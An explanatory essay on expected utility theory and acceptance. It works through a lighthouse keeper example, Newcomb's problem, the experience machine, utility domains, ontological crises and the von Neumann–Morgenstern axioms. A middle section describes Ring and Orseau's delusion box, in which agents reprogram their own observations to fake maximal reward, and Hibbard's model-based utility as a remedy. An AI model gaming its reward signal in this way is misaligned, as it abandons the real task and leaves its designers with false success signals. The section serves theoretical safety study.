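# Utility functions and acceptance: how an agent's goals decide what it accepts, refuses, continues or consents to

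## How an expected-utility decision is set up

Expected utility theory is an account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, then adds the results. It picks the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli stated an early version of this rule in 1738, in a discussion of gambles. Between 1926 and 1954, Frank Ramsey, then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then Leonard Savage derived it from axioms about preference, and it remains the standard theory of rational choice.

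Because the utilities come from the agent, the same rule covers whether to accept or refuse a situation, which people often treat as a matter of temperament. Two agents with different utilities can agree about every fact and still reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

Economists have also used the theory to describe and predict what people do. Its predictions are often poor, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, that doesn't settle whether people *should* choose this way. The normative theory, about how an agent should choose, is relevant to acceptance.

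### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a lighthouse keeper's term at a remote station is ending, and the lighthouse authority offers him another year. He can accept or go home on the next supply boat, but he does not know whether the coming year will be good, with calm seas and regular mail, or bad.

The keeper is the agent. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) calls any entity an agent if it has the resources to represent, evaluate and change its environment coherently, so a committee or a legislature can be one too. The keeper's options are staying and leaving. Bradley requires that an agent be able both to perform an option and to forgo it, so a keeper who can't leave because his supply boat has sunk has no decision to make about leaving.

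States are the ways the world might be that the agent does not control and that affect how its choice turns out. The keeper's two states are good conditions at the station and bad conditions. The states must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that exactly one of them is true. An outcome is what the agent ends up with if it takes a given option in a given state. The keeper cares about outcomes for their own sake, and about options only for the outcomes they bring.

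The last two parts of the problem are probabilities, which measure how likely the states are, and utilities, which measure how much the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose the keeper thinks a good year has a 0.7 chance, and he assigns a utility of 1 to a good year, 0 to a bad year and 0.6 to leaving.

| | Good conditions (probability 0.7) | Bad conditions (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
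| Stay | A good year: utility 1 | A bad year: utility 0 |
| Leave | Home on the mainland: utility 0.6 | Home on the mainland: utility 0.6 |

The formula for the expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) · U(o)

To calculate the expected utility of an action A, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome, supposing the agent takes A, and adds up the results. Staying has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Leaving has an expected utility of 0.6 whatever the conditions at the station, so the keeper should accept the year.

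In decision theory, each row of the table is a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to 1. Staying is a lottery with two possible outcomes, and leaving is a lottery with one certain outcome.

Now only the keeper's goals have changed. He cares more about company and rates leaving at 0.8 relative to the two kinds of year on the rock. The station and the chance of a good year are the same, so the expected utility of staying is still 0.7. That is less than the 0.8 he gets by going home, so he should refuse.

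His ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both versions: a good year first, leaving second, a bad year last. So the order of an agent's preferences does not determine what it should do under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility illustrates this with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. A walker assigns utility 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, in the same order, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The distances between the outcomes also matter, and von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure them from an agent's preferences among gambles.

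### Probability, supposing the agent chooses A

Many theorists take the probabilities in the formula to be the agent's own degrees of belief. Others use objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The calculation is the same under all three interpretations.

Decision theorists disagree about what "given A" means. Evidential decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, read it as ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability that A and o both happen divided by the probability of A. Causal decision theorists, building on Savage, add up the probabilities of the states in which A would lead to o. The two readings lead to different choices in the Newcomb problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000, and the agent may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor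 has already put $1 million in the closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would take both.

Suppose the predictor's forecast is right nine times in ten, whichever choice the agent makes, and assume for now that utility equals dollars. On the evidential reading, taking one box has an expected utility of 900,000 and taking both has 101,000. On the causal reading, the money is already in the box or not, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

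The keeper can ignore this dispute. His decision to stay is neither a cause nor a sign of fair weather. When acts and states are independent in this way, and each act has a definite outcome in each state, the two readings give the same numbers.

### Fixed goals and changing beliefs

In Savage's version of the theory, desires are about outcomes and beliefs are about states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents this as a neat separation. It gives "holding goals fixed" a precise meaning, which is that the utilities stay the same while the probabilities may change with new evidence.

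Suppose leaving scores 0.6 again, and the keeper reads the station's old logbooks and lowers his estimate of the probability of a good year from 0.7 to 0.5. Staying now scores 0.5, so he should go home. He has moved from acceptance to refusal, as he did when leaving rose to 0.8, but this time because of new information.

News can also be worth seeking. If a perfectly reliable forecast were available, he would stay when it predicted a good year and leave otherwise. His expected utility before hearing it would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, compared with 0.7 if he decided without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent should always look at free evidence that may bear on its decision.

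Savage requires the agent's beliefs about the states and the desirability of outcomes to be independent of each other. Bradley notes that Ken Binmore calls this Aesop's principle, presumably after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A keeper violates it if he hears that a bad year is likely and then tells himself that bad years are not so bad, because his belief has changed his utilities. He also violates it if he thinks a good year is likely because he badly wants one.

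It can be hard to tell whether an agent has learned something new or changed its goals. Suppose the keeper raises the utility he assigns to leaving from 0.6 to 0.8 because he has learned that his sister has a spare room. His goals may not have changed, because "home on the mainland" was a loose description and he now knows more about what it includes. For the example to show a change of goals, the keeper must have already known about the room and come to value it more.

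The theory does not test the goals themselves. *Preferences and Utility*, a chapter in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states that rationality imposes no conditions on what the utility function looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which values are appropriate. A keeper who prefers storms to calm is eccentric, but he can still be rational in this sense if his preferences fit together. Bradley is more cautious, saying only that an agent's standards for evaluating outcomes are "often" among the givens of its problem.

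The assumption that people have fixed goals is doubtful. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, observe that rational choice theorists usually assume fixed preferences and say little about their origin. In their model, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the alternatives motivate the agent, and can change when new properties begin to do so. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, reports that many observations have challenged the assumption of fixed tastes. Economists have mostly responded by adding factors such as habit or social status to the utility function, so that they can explain an apparent change of taste as a fixed taste responding to new circumstances.

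The keeper can still calculate his expected utilities, but the answer holds only relative to the utilities he has when he chooses. If a year alone on the rock would make him love solitude, that does not change the calculation unless he already cares about becoming that kind of person.

### Utility, feeling, money and moral value

The word "utility" is easy to misread, partly because its meaning has changed. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in Broome's *Utility* (1991), used it to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. In modern decision theory it normally represents preference, so one outcome has more utility for an agent than another if the agent prefers it.

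Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave the two senses of utility separate names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and does not mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

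People with normal memories can show the same gap. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus some more. When the participants had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer. In a second run with 37 new participants, 65 per cent did.

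Kahneman and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and give its length almost no weight. The finding comes from short episodes with passive participants, and it applies to choices made from memory, whereas people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always pick the short one.

This result is not a serious problem for decision theory. Most participants preferred the longer trial, and their decision utilities reflect that preference. Calling it a mistake requires a further judgement that felt pain is what ought to count here. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this, and apply their own theory only where someone has made such a judgement. The keeper's 1 and 0 are decision utilities too. If he remembers last year mainly by its worst storm and its fine final week, they may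 be a poor guide to how most of his days felt, and the expected-utility calculation will not show this.

Utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent pursues something relative to the other things it pursues. In the example from Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent that likes chocolate ice cream is pursuing the ice cream, not utility. The agent need not have the number in its head.

Money is also different from utility. Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket, on sale for 9,000 ducats, with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket returns 10,000 ducats on average, and it can make sense for a rich man to buy it and for a pauper to keep his money. The prizes are the same for both men, so the ducats must matter more to one than to the other.

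Utility is also distinct from moral value and personal wellbeing. Expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences. A parent may prefer dying to letting a child die, and the parent's utilities will reflect that. Utilitarianism, the moral view that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, shares little with the theory except part of its name. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome thinks the shared word has done damage, because economists and philosophers slide from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her". In his example, what is good in a person's day is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. If utility measured her good, one hour for certain would have to be exactly as good for her as a coin toss between two hours and none. That may be true, but it is a substantive claim about risk and wellbeing, which a definition cannot establish.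 Some philosophers do interpret utility as objective betterness, and the formula permits this, but they still have to argue for that interpretation.

For the same reason, the keeper's 0.8 can't be used to compare him with a colleague who puts leaving at 0.6. Each number places leaving between that man's own bad year and his own good year. The colleague might enjoy the mainland more than the keeper would and still give leaving a lower number, because he enjoys a good year at the station so much more.

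### What "acceptable" can mean

Preferences compare options, so the utilities that represent them are comparative too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes that an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions. The keeper's bad year has utility 0 because it is the worst outcome on his list and 0 is a convenient number for the bottom of a scale. The 0 does not mean that the year would be worthless, or that a slightly worse one would be bad in some new way. The theory therefore defines when one option is at least as good as another, but not when an option is acceptable.

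As a working definition, an arrangement is acceptable to an agent if its expected utility, calculated from the agent's own utilities and probabilities, is at least as high as that of the agent's outside option, which is what the agent gets if it refuses. If the agent could do several things after refusing, the outside option is the one with the highest expected utility. A tie counts as acceptable, although refusing would be equally rational.

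On this definition, an arrangement can become unacceptable without getting any worse. The year at the station scored 0.7 both times, but the keeper turned it down the second time because he had come to value home more. A bad arrangement can also be acceptable if the alternative is worse. If leaving meant a winter crossing in a leaking boat, and scored 0.1, the keeper would accept a station with a 0.2 chance of a good year, though he might still think it a wretched posting. Many people use "acceptable" more strictly, for whatever meets some fixed minimum. A keeper who will not serve more than a day's sail from a doctor would turn down the wretched posting if it were farther away than that, even with the leaking boat as his only way home.

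## What counts as an outcome

Before the keeper could assign utilities in his table, he had to choose its three entries: a good year, a bad year and home on the mainland. These entries are the domain of his utility function, the set of things it scores. Changing the domain can turn acceptance into refusal even if his beliefs stay the same.

After reading the logbooks, the keeper refused another year because staying scored 0.5 and leaving scored 0.6. He was scoring the whole year as he would live through it, storms included. Suppose instead that his utility function covers only how things stand when the year is over. If he stays, he will end the year at home with his wages whatever the weather, which he scores at 1. Being home without them scores 0.6. He now accepts, although the storms are as likely and as unpleasant as before.

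### Four domains

A utility function on world states scores the world at one moment, such as the end of the keeper's year. A utility function on histories scores the whole course of events, which matters to anyone who cares how things came about. A keeper who served his term and one who deserted may be equally healthy, rich and well liked a year later. A utility function on states must then give both outcomes the same score, unless the state includes some trace of the desertion.

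Utilities can also attach to the agent's own observations or experiences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes one such view, that utility is pleasure, as widespread until the early 20th century. On that view, two outcomes that feel the same to the agent have the same utility, even if they differ in other ways.

Richard Jeffrey, using a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved in 1966, assigned utilities to propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, such as "it will rain today". Where Savage keeps the objects of belief and desire apart, Jeffrey gives every proposition both a probability and a utility, including propositions about what the agent will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Jeffrey interprets the utility of a proposition as its news value, meaning how happy or disappointed the agent would be to learn that it was true. If X and Y cannot both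 be true, the utility of "X or Y" is their average, weighted by probability:

U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose the keeper again gives a good year a 0.7 chance and thinks he is as likely to stay as to go. "I stay and the year is good" has probability 0.35 and utility 1, and "I stay and the year is bad" has probability 0.15 and utility 0. The formula gives "I stay" a utility of 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, the same as in the original table.

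Jeffrey's approach has drawbacks. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that an agent should not assign probabilities to acts it is still deliberating about. An agent's preferences also determine its probabilities less precisely under Bolker's axioms than under Savage's.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues for treating outcomes as propositions rather than worlds. He prefers to start from whatever the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. The agent then needs to evaluate only events, such as "the light burned all night", and no description of an entire world has to exist. Demski is arguing against the view that a rational agent has a utility function on complete physical configurations of the universe, and that a computer could calculate it. On that view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function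 that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

Demski illustrates the difference with a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. Each possible history can be written as an endless string of digits, with 1 for the day of the press and 0 for every other day. A program that calculates a history's utility has to search for the 1, and it never finishes if there isn't one. An agent that evaluates propositions needs only the probability p that it will ever press the button, which gives an expected utility of 10p − 10(1 − p). This is 8 when p is 0.9, and falls to 2 if days of delay lower p to 0.6. Demski adds that such an agent would press the button at once, and that he has not solved the logical puzzle behind the example. A reviewer of his essay doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer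 cannot calculate.

### The experience machine

In 1974, Nozick described a machine that could give a person any experiences they wanted. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and would believe it was all really happening.

Suppose someone offers the keeper a year in this machine, where he would experience a perfect year at the lighthouse. If he accepts, nobody will tend the real light while he is in the machine. If he declines, he will stay at the real lighthouse, with a 0.7 chance of a good year. In a good year he feels well and the light guides ships every night. In a bad year he is miserable and storms keep putting the light out.

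| | How the year feels to him | What happens at the station |
|---|---|---|
| A good year | 1 | 1 |
| A bad year | 0 | 0 |
| A year in the machine | 1 | 0 |

If his utility function is defined over experiences, the machine scores 1 and the real station 0.7, so he enters. He cannot score the machine lower for being fake, because a perfect year in the tank and a perfect year on the rock count as the same outcome. If his utility function is defined over what happens at the station, the machine scores 0 and he refuses. He refuses even if he fully believes that he would be happy in the tank and never find out the truth, because he chooses beforehand, when he knows that the light would go untended.

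Most people probably care about both. If the keeper gives weight w to how the year feels and 1 − w to what happens at the station, the machine scores w. The station still scores 0.7, since a real year has the same score in both columns. He enters the machine if w is above 0.7 and refuses if it is below.

Nozick expected people to refuse the experience machine, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. A refusal supports this conclusion only if the person accepts the terms of the example. Someone who suspects that the machine will break down, or who dislikes drastic changes, might refuse even if their utility function depends only on experiences.

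### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a formal counterpart of this choice for artificial agents. Its agents are modeled on AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no real computer could run. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and its utility function assigns a number to the history of actions and observations.

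Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action, so it can give itself any observations it chooses.

Take a reinforcement-learning agent, for which each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1 and the utility is that reward. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let p be its probability that there is one, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least p, because the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most

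p · r + (1 − p) · 1

This is a generous upper limit, because it assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. Trying the box is better once p exceeds this amount, which happens when

p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.7 will therefore use the box by the time it is about 77 per cent sure that the box exists. At an average reward of 0.9, the figure is about 91 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the confidence it needs.

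They reach the same conclusion about two other agents. One counts its goal as achieved when it receives certain observations, so it programs the box to produce the shortest sequence that qualifies. The other gets utility from predicting its next observation, so it feeds itself predictable observations. Both have to block out the real environment to do this, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still receive the rest of its information.

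A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, gains utility as its observations rule out more of the environments it had thought possible. It wrote the box's output itself and can learn little from it, so it does not keep using the box. This agent's utility also depends on its observations, so the domain alone does not determine whether an agent deludes itself. Self-delusion depends on whether the agent can produce high-scoring observations without the events that normally cause them. Most of Ring and Orseau's arguments for these claims are not full proofs.

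Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes changing the domain. His agent calculates utility in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, choosing the program that best combines a good fit with a short description. It then scores the states of the environment in that model. The agent may not know which hidden states occurred, so it averages over the possibilities:

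u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) · u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states. The designer cannot know in advance what the model will look like, so they must describe the goal in terms the agent can later match to part of the model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must first learn enough to identify John Smith and his health in its model.

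Hibbard tests the idea in a small environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent can normally see two of them, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a repeating pattern that the agent can learn, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that something disturbs the pattern. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it replace the two values it sees with any it chooses.

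If the agent uses the box, it can no longer see disturbances. After 50 steps, the chance that none has occurred is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.6, so its guesses about the hidden variable become less reliable. The agent's model predicts this, so it leaves the box alone. The two visible values are useful to it only as evidence about the hidden variable, which faked values don't provide.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples of this kind but does not prove it for agents in general. He notes that if the environment were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe it. The agent also fails if its description of the goal matches nothing in the model. A wrong model can be more dangerous than a delusion box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines shooting himself in the head because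 he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

### How finely to tell outcomes apart

An agent also has to decide how much detail an outcome includes. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes a man, Maurice, whose preferences seem inconsistent. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and he prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying home, he prefers mountaineering, because it would be cowardly to stay home.

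He therefore prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. No utility function can represent these preferences, because home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome than mountaineering, and mountaineering than home.

Maurice can reply that "home" covers two different outcomes. Staying home after turning down Rome is merely restful, and staying home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. If he counts them separately, his ranking is:

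1. Home, after turning down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, after turning down mountaineering

The cycle has gone, and he can assign these outcomes utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Outcomes often have to be described in detail. Savage's theory requires an outcome to have the same utility in every state of the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person planning an outing can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, and does not know whether their friends will go to the beach or the tennis courts. "I have a bathing suit" is too coarse to be an outcome, and "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" is specific enough, because the suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts.

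But adding detail to outcomes can create a problem elsewhere in Savage's theory, which assumes that for every outcome, some act produces it in every state. Critics already find this implausible for an outcome such as total bliss for everyone, since in one of the states a meteor might wipe out the human race. Maurice's new outcomes make the assumption even harder to believe, because no act would leave him at home after turning down Rome in a state where nobody had offered him Rome.

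Broome's main worry is that if Maurice can always redescribe his outcomes, he can excuse any preferences. Whenever two of his choices conflict, he can say that the circumstances differed and count the results as different outcomes. The requirement that preferences be consistent would then rule nothing out. The same worry applies when defenders of expected utility theory answer apparent counterexamples by redescribing the outcomes, which Mongin and Baccelli (2020) call the redefinition strategy in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*.

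Broome's solution is to limit redescription. An agent may prefer one outcome to another only if they differ in a way that justifies the preference. Cowardice could justify ranking one way of staying home below the other, so Maurice's defence may succeed. If the only difference were that one offer came on a Tuesday, his defence would fail and his preferences would still be cyclic.

This limit makes the theory less neutral about goals, because someone has to judge which differences justify a preference, and the agent's own preferences cannot settle that. Broome concludes that coherent preferences are not enough. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent. On this view, the theory does not address whether the description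 is legitimate, and Broome's argument shows the need for a separate theory of how to describe decision problems. On either view, the axioms alone do not determine whether Maurice has one way of staying home or two.

### Whether any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a related objection about utilities on histories. An observer who has recorded everything an agent did can write down a utility function that gives 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. The agent has maximised this function, whatever it did. Any observed behaviour is therefore consistent with the agent's being coherent, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches.

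Shah concludes that calling something an expected-utility maximiser does not show that it has goals in the ordinary sense. It also does not show what the agent will accept, because the keeper would be maximising some utility function whether he signed up for another year or tore up the contract.

A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers three ways to limit which utility functions count, and rejects them all. Requiring the function to be simple would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to be about world states would also exclude human values, because people care about whole histories and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring it to be comprehensible to humans would exclude the utility function of a machine that had worked out and adopted the values of an octopus.

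An observer can still reasonably prefer a simpler utility function without a strict rule about how complex one may be. The function that rewards the keeper's exact history takes about as long to write down as the history itself, and doesn't predict what he will do next. "He values company and dislikes storms" is short, fits many of his past choices, and predicts that he will refuse a lonelier station.

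*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. The AI Impacts page with the twitching creature also accepts the logic, but argues that agents face pressure towards such behaviour because, whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent values and maximising the expected total. This seems right for an agent that already cares about something and notices that its choices conflict, but it does not show that the twitching creature cares about anything.

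Broome's limit on redescription would also exclude the observer's made-up function, because a slight difference between two twitches does not justify preferring one to the other. But applying the limit here requires an outside judgement about which differences justify a preference, as it did in Maurice's case.

The objection is weaker when an agent uses the theory to decide what to do. The keeper starts with his utilities and probabilities instead of fitting a utility function to his behavior afterward. In the original table, those utilities and probabilities rule out going home. Shah's point matters most to an observer who has seen only the agent's behavior and wants to predict what the agent will accept.

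### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent can learn which state it is in without changing its list of possible outcomes, but sometimes it learns that the list itself was wrong. The Alignment Forum's page *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals may then stop making sense.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem for artificial agents. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all. The agent's utility function then has nothing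 to apply to.

An agent whose utility function covers only its own observations avoids the problem, because the set of possible observations stays the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. Utilities over observations survive a change of ontology best, but they are also the most vulnerable to the delusion box.

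De Blanc proposes translating new states back into old ones. Let U be the utility function on the old states, and let φ map each new state to the old state it most resembles, or to several old states with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of U over the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, he also uses a second map from old states to new ones. He chooses the pair of maps that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about what the agent will observe and where its actions will lead.

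His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program matched the two left ends and the two right ends. It also matched the second new square to the second old one, and the fourth new square to the third old one. It split the middle square almost equally between the second and third old squares. The translated utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four old squares, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth new square and about 0.5 to the middle one, although the original utility function gave no square an intermediate value.

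De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor example, his search could reach different answers on different runs, and he reported the best of ten.

Demski's propositions might make such crises less common. An agent that cares about "the room is warm" can keep that goal when it stops believing in classical atoms, as long as it still has a use for the word "warm". The reviewer of his essay agrees the problem is real but thinks he only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how it revises their utilities as it learns.

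Suppose the keeper took his post as a penance and has since lost his faith. "A year of penance" is no longer a possible outcome for him, so he has to decide what it corresponds to in his new view of the world. He may still prefer staying to going home if the closest match is a year of self-discipline, but he will probably leave if it is a year of pointless discomfort. His old utility function does not determine which match to use.

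## From preferences to numbers: the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction

So far we have assumed the keeper's utilities: 1 for a good year, 0 for a bad one and 0.6 for going home. Early in the 20th century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that such numbers meant anything. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns the order of the three drinks, but utilities of 100, 0 and −8 fit that order just as well as 3, 2 and 1. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this the ordinalist challenge. It threatens the whole theory, which depends on how far apart outcomes are in utility as well as on their order.

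Ramsey found an answer in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published a simpler one in 1944. Choices between certain outcomes reveal only the order of an agent's preferences, but choices between gambles also reveal how far apart the outcomes are. If the keeper can either go home or gamble on a good year or a bad one, the highest chance of a bad year the keeper would accept shows where going home lies between the two.

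### The four axioms

The construction starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries. A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means it is indifferent, and A ≿ B means either is true. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B can each be an outcome or another lottery.

Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries:

Exactly one of A ≻ B, B ≻ A and A ∼ B is true.

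The keeper violates this axiom if he cannot rank a year at the lighthouse against a year nursing his mother, and still cannot when the authority adds a pound to his pay. If he had been exactly indifferent, the extra pound would have made him prefer the lighthouse.

Transitivity means that preferences carry over from one comparison to the next:

If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. If A ∼ B and B ∼ C, then A ∼ C.

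If the keeper prefers a good year to going home, and going home to a bad year, he must prefer a good year to a bad one. Maurice's preferences, taken at face value, broke this rule. The rule also covers indifference, where it is easier to break than it looks. If each cup of coffee in a long row has one more grain of sugar than the cup before, a man who cannot taste a single extra grain may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet prefer the first cup to the last.

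Continuity concerns three lotteries in order of preference:

If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

The keeper prefers to gamble on the station if a good year is likely enough, and to go home if it is unlikely enough. He would violate continuity if he turned down a better posting whenever it carried any chance of drowning, however small.

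Independence says that a part common to two lotteries makes no difference to the choice between them:

A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0.

Suppose the authority tosses a coin. On tails the keeper goes to the stores depot, and on heads he gets the posting he asked for. If he prefers a sheltered harbour light to the rock, he should ask for the harbour light, however much he likes or dislikes the depot.

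*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, reduction, which many presentations build into the definition of a lottery. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities. For example, a 0.5 chance of getting a ticket that wins with probability 0.4 must be as good as a ticket that wins the same prize with probability 0.2. This excludes an agent that enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw, unless the suspense is counted as part of the outcome.

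The proof needs the agent's preferences to satisfy these conditions, whether or not rationality demands that they do.

### Building the scale

Assume that the list of outcomes is finite. Completeness and transitivity let the agent rank them all, so there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between everything, and any constant will serve as its utility function. The rest of the argument covers the other case, b ≻ w.

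Between two lotteries over the best outcome, b, and the worst, w, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of b. Suppose the first gives b with probability p and the second with a smaller probability q. The lotteries can be matched so that both give b with probability q, both give w with probability 1 − p, and in the remaining p − q the first gives b while the second gives w. Since the agent prefers b to w, independence implies that it prefers the first lottery.

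Now take an outcome o that lies strictly between b and w. At high chances of b the agent prefers the lottery to o, and at low chances it prefers o, so there is a dividing value u. Suppose the agent still preferred the lottery at u to o. By continuity, it could exchange a small enough share of that lottery for w and still have something better than o. But the new lottery has a chance of b below u, where no lottery is better than o. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the lottery at u cannot be worse than o. By completeness the agent is therefore indifferent between o and the lottery:

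o ∼ ub + (1 − u)w

Call u the utility of o, or U(o). The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

The last step is to show that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility. Let L give outcomes o₁, o₂, … with probabilities q₁, q₂, … . By independence, the agent can replace each outcome with the lottery between b and w that it finds equally good, and the result will be as good as L. Only b and w are now left as prizes, and the total chance of b is

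q₁U(o₁) + q₂U(o₂) + …

This is the expected utility of L. Every lottery is thus equivalent to some chance of the best outcome, and because a higher chance is better, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms. Results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's are called representation theorems.

Decision theorists call the proof's central question the standard gamble. Suppose the authority can set the keeper's chance of a good year at the station. At a chance of 0.5 he would rather go home, and at 0.7 he would rather stay. The authority tries values in between until it finds that he is indifferent at 0.6. Going home therefore has a utility of 0.6, the number in his original table.

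The authority can now offer him a coin toss he has never considered, in which heads sends him home and tails gives him a 0.7 chance of a good year. He values going home the same as a 0.6 chance of a good year, so the offer is equivalent to a chance of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Because 0.65 is more than 0.6, he should prefer the offer to going home for certain.

The same scale can include outcomes better than a good year or worse than a bad one. If the keeper is indifferent between a good year for certain and an even chance of promotion or a bad year, promotion must have a utility of 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If he is indifferent between a bad year for certain and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of a good year and a 0.1 chance of shipwreck, shipwreck must have a utility of −9, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0.

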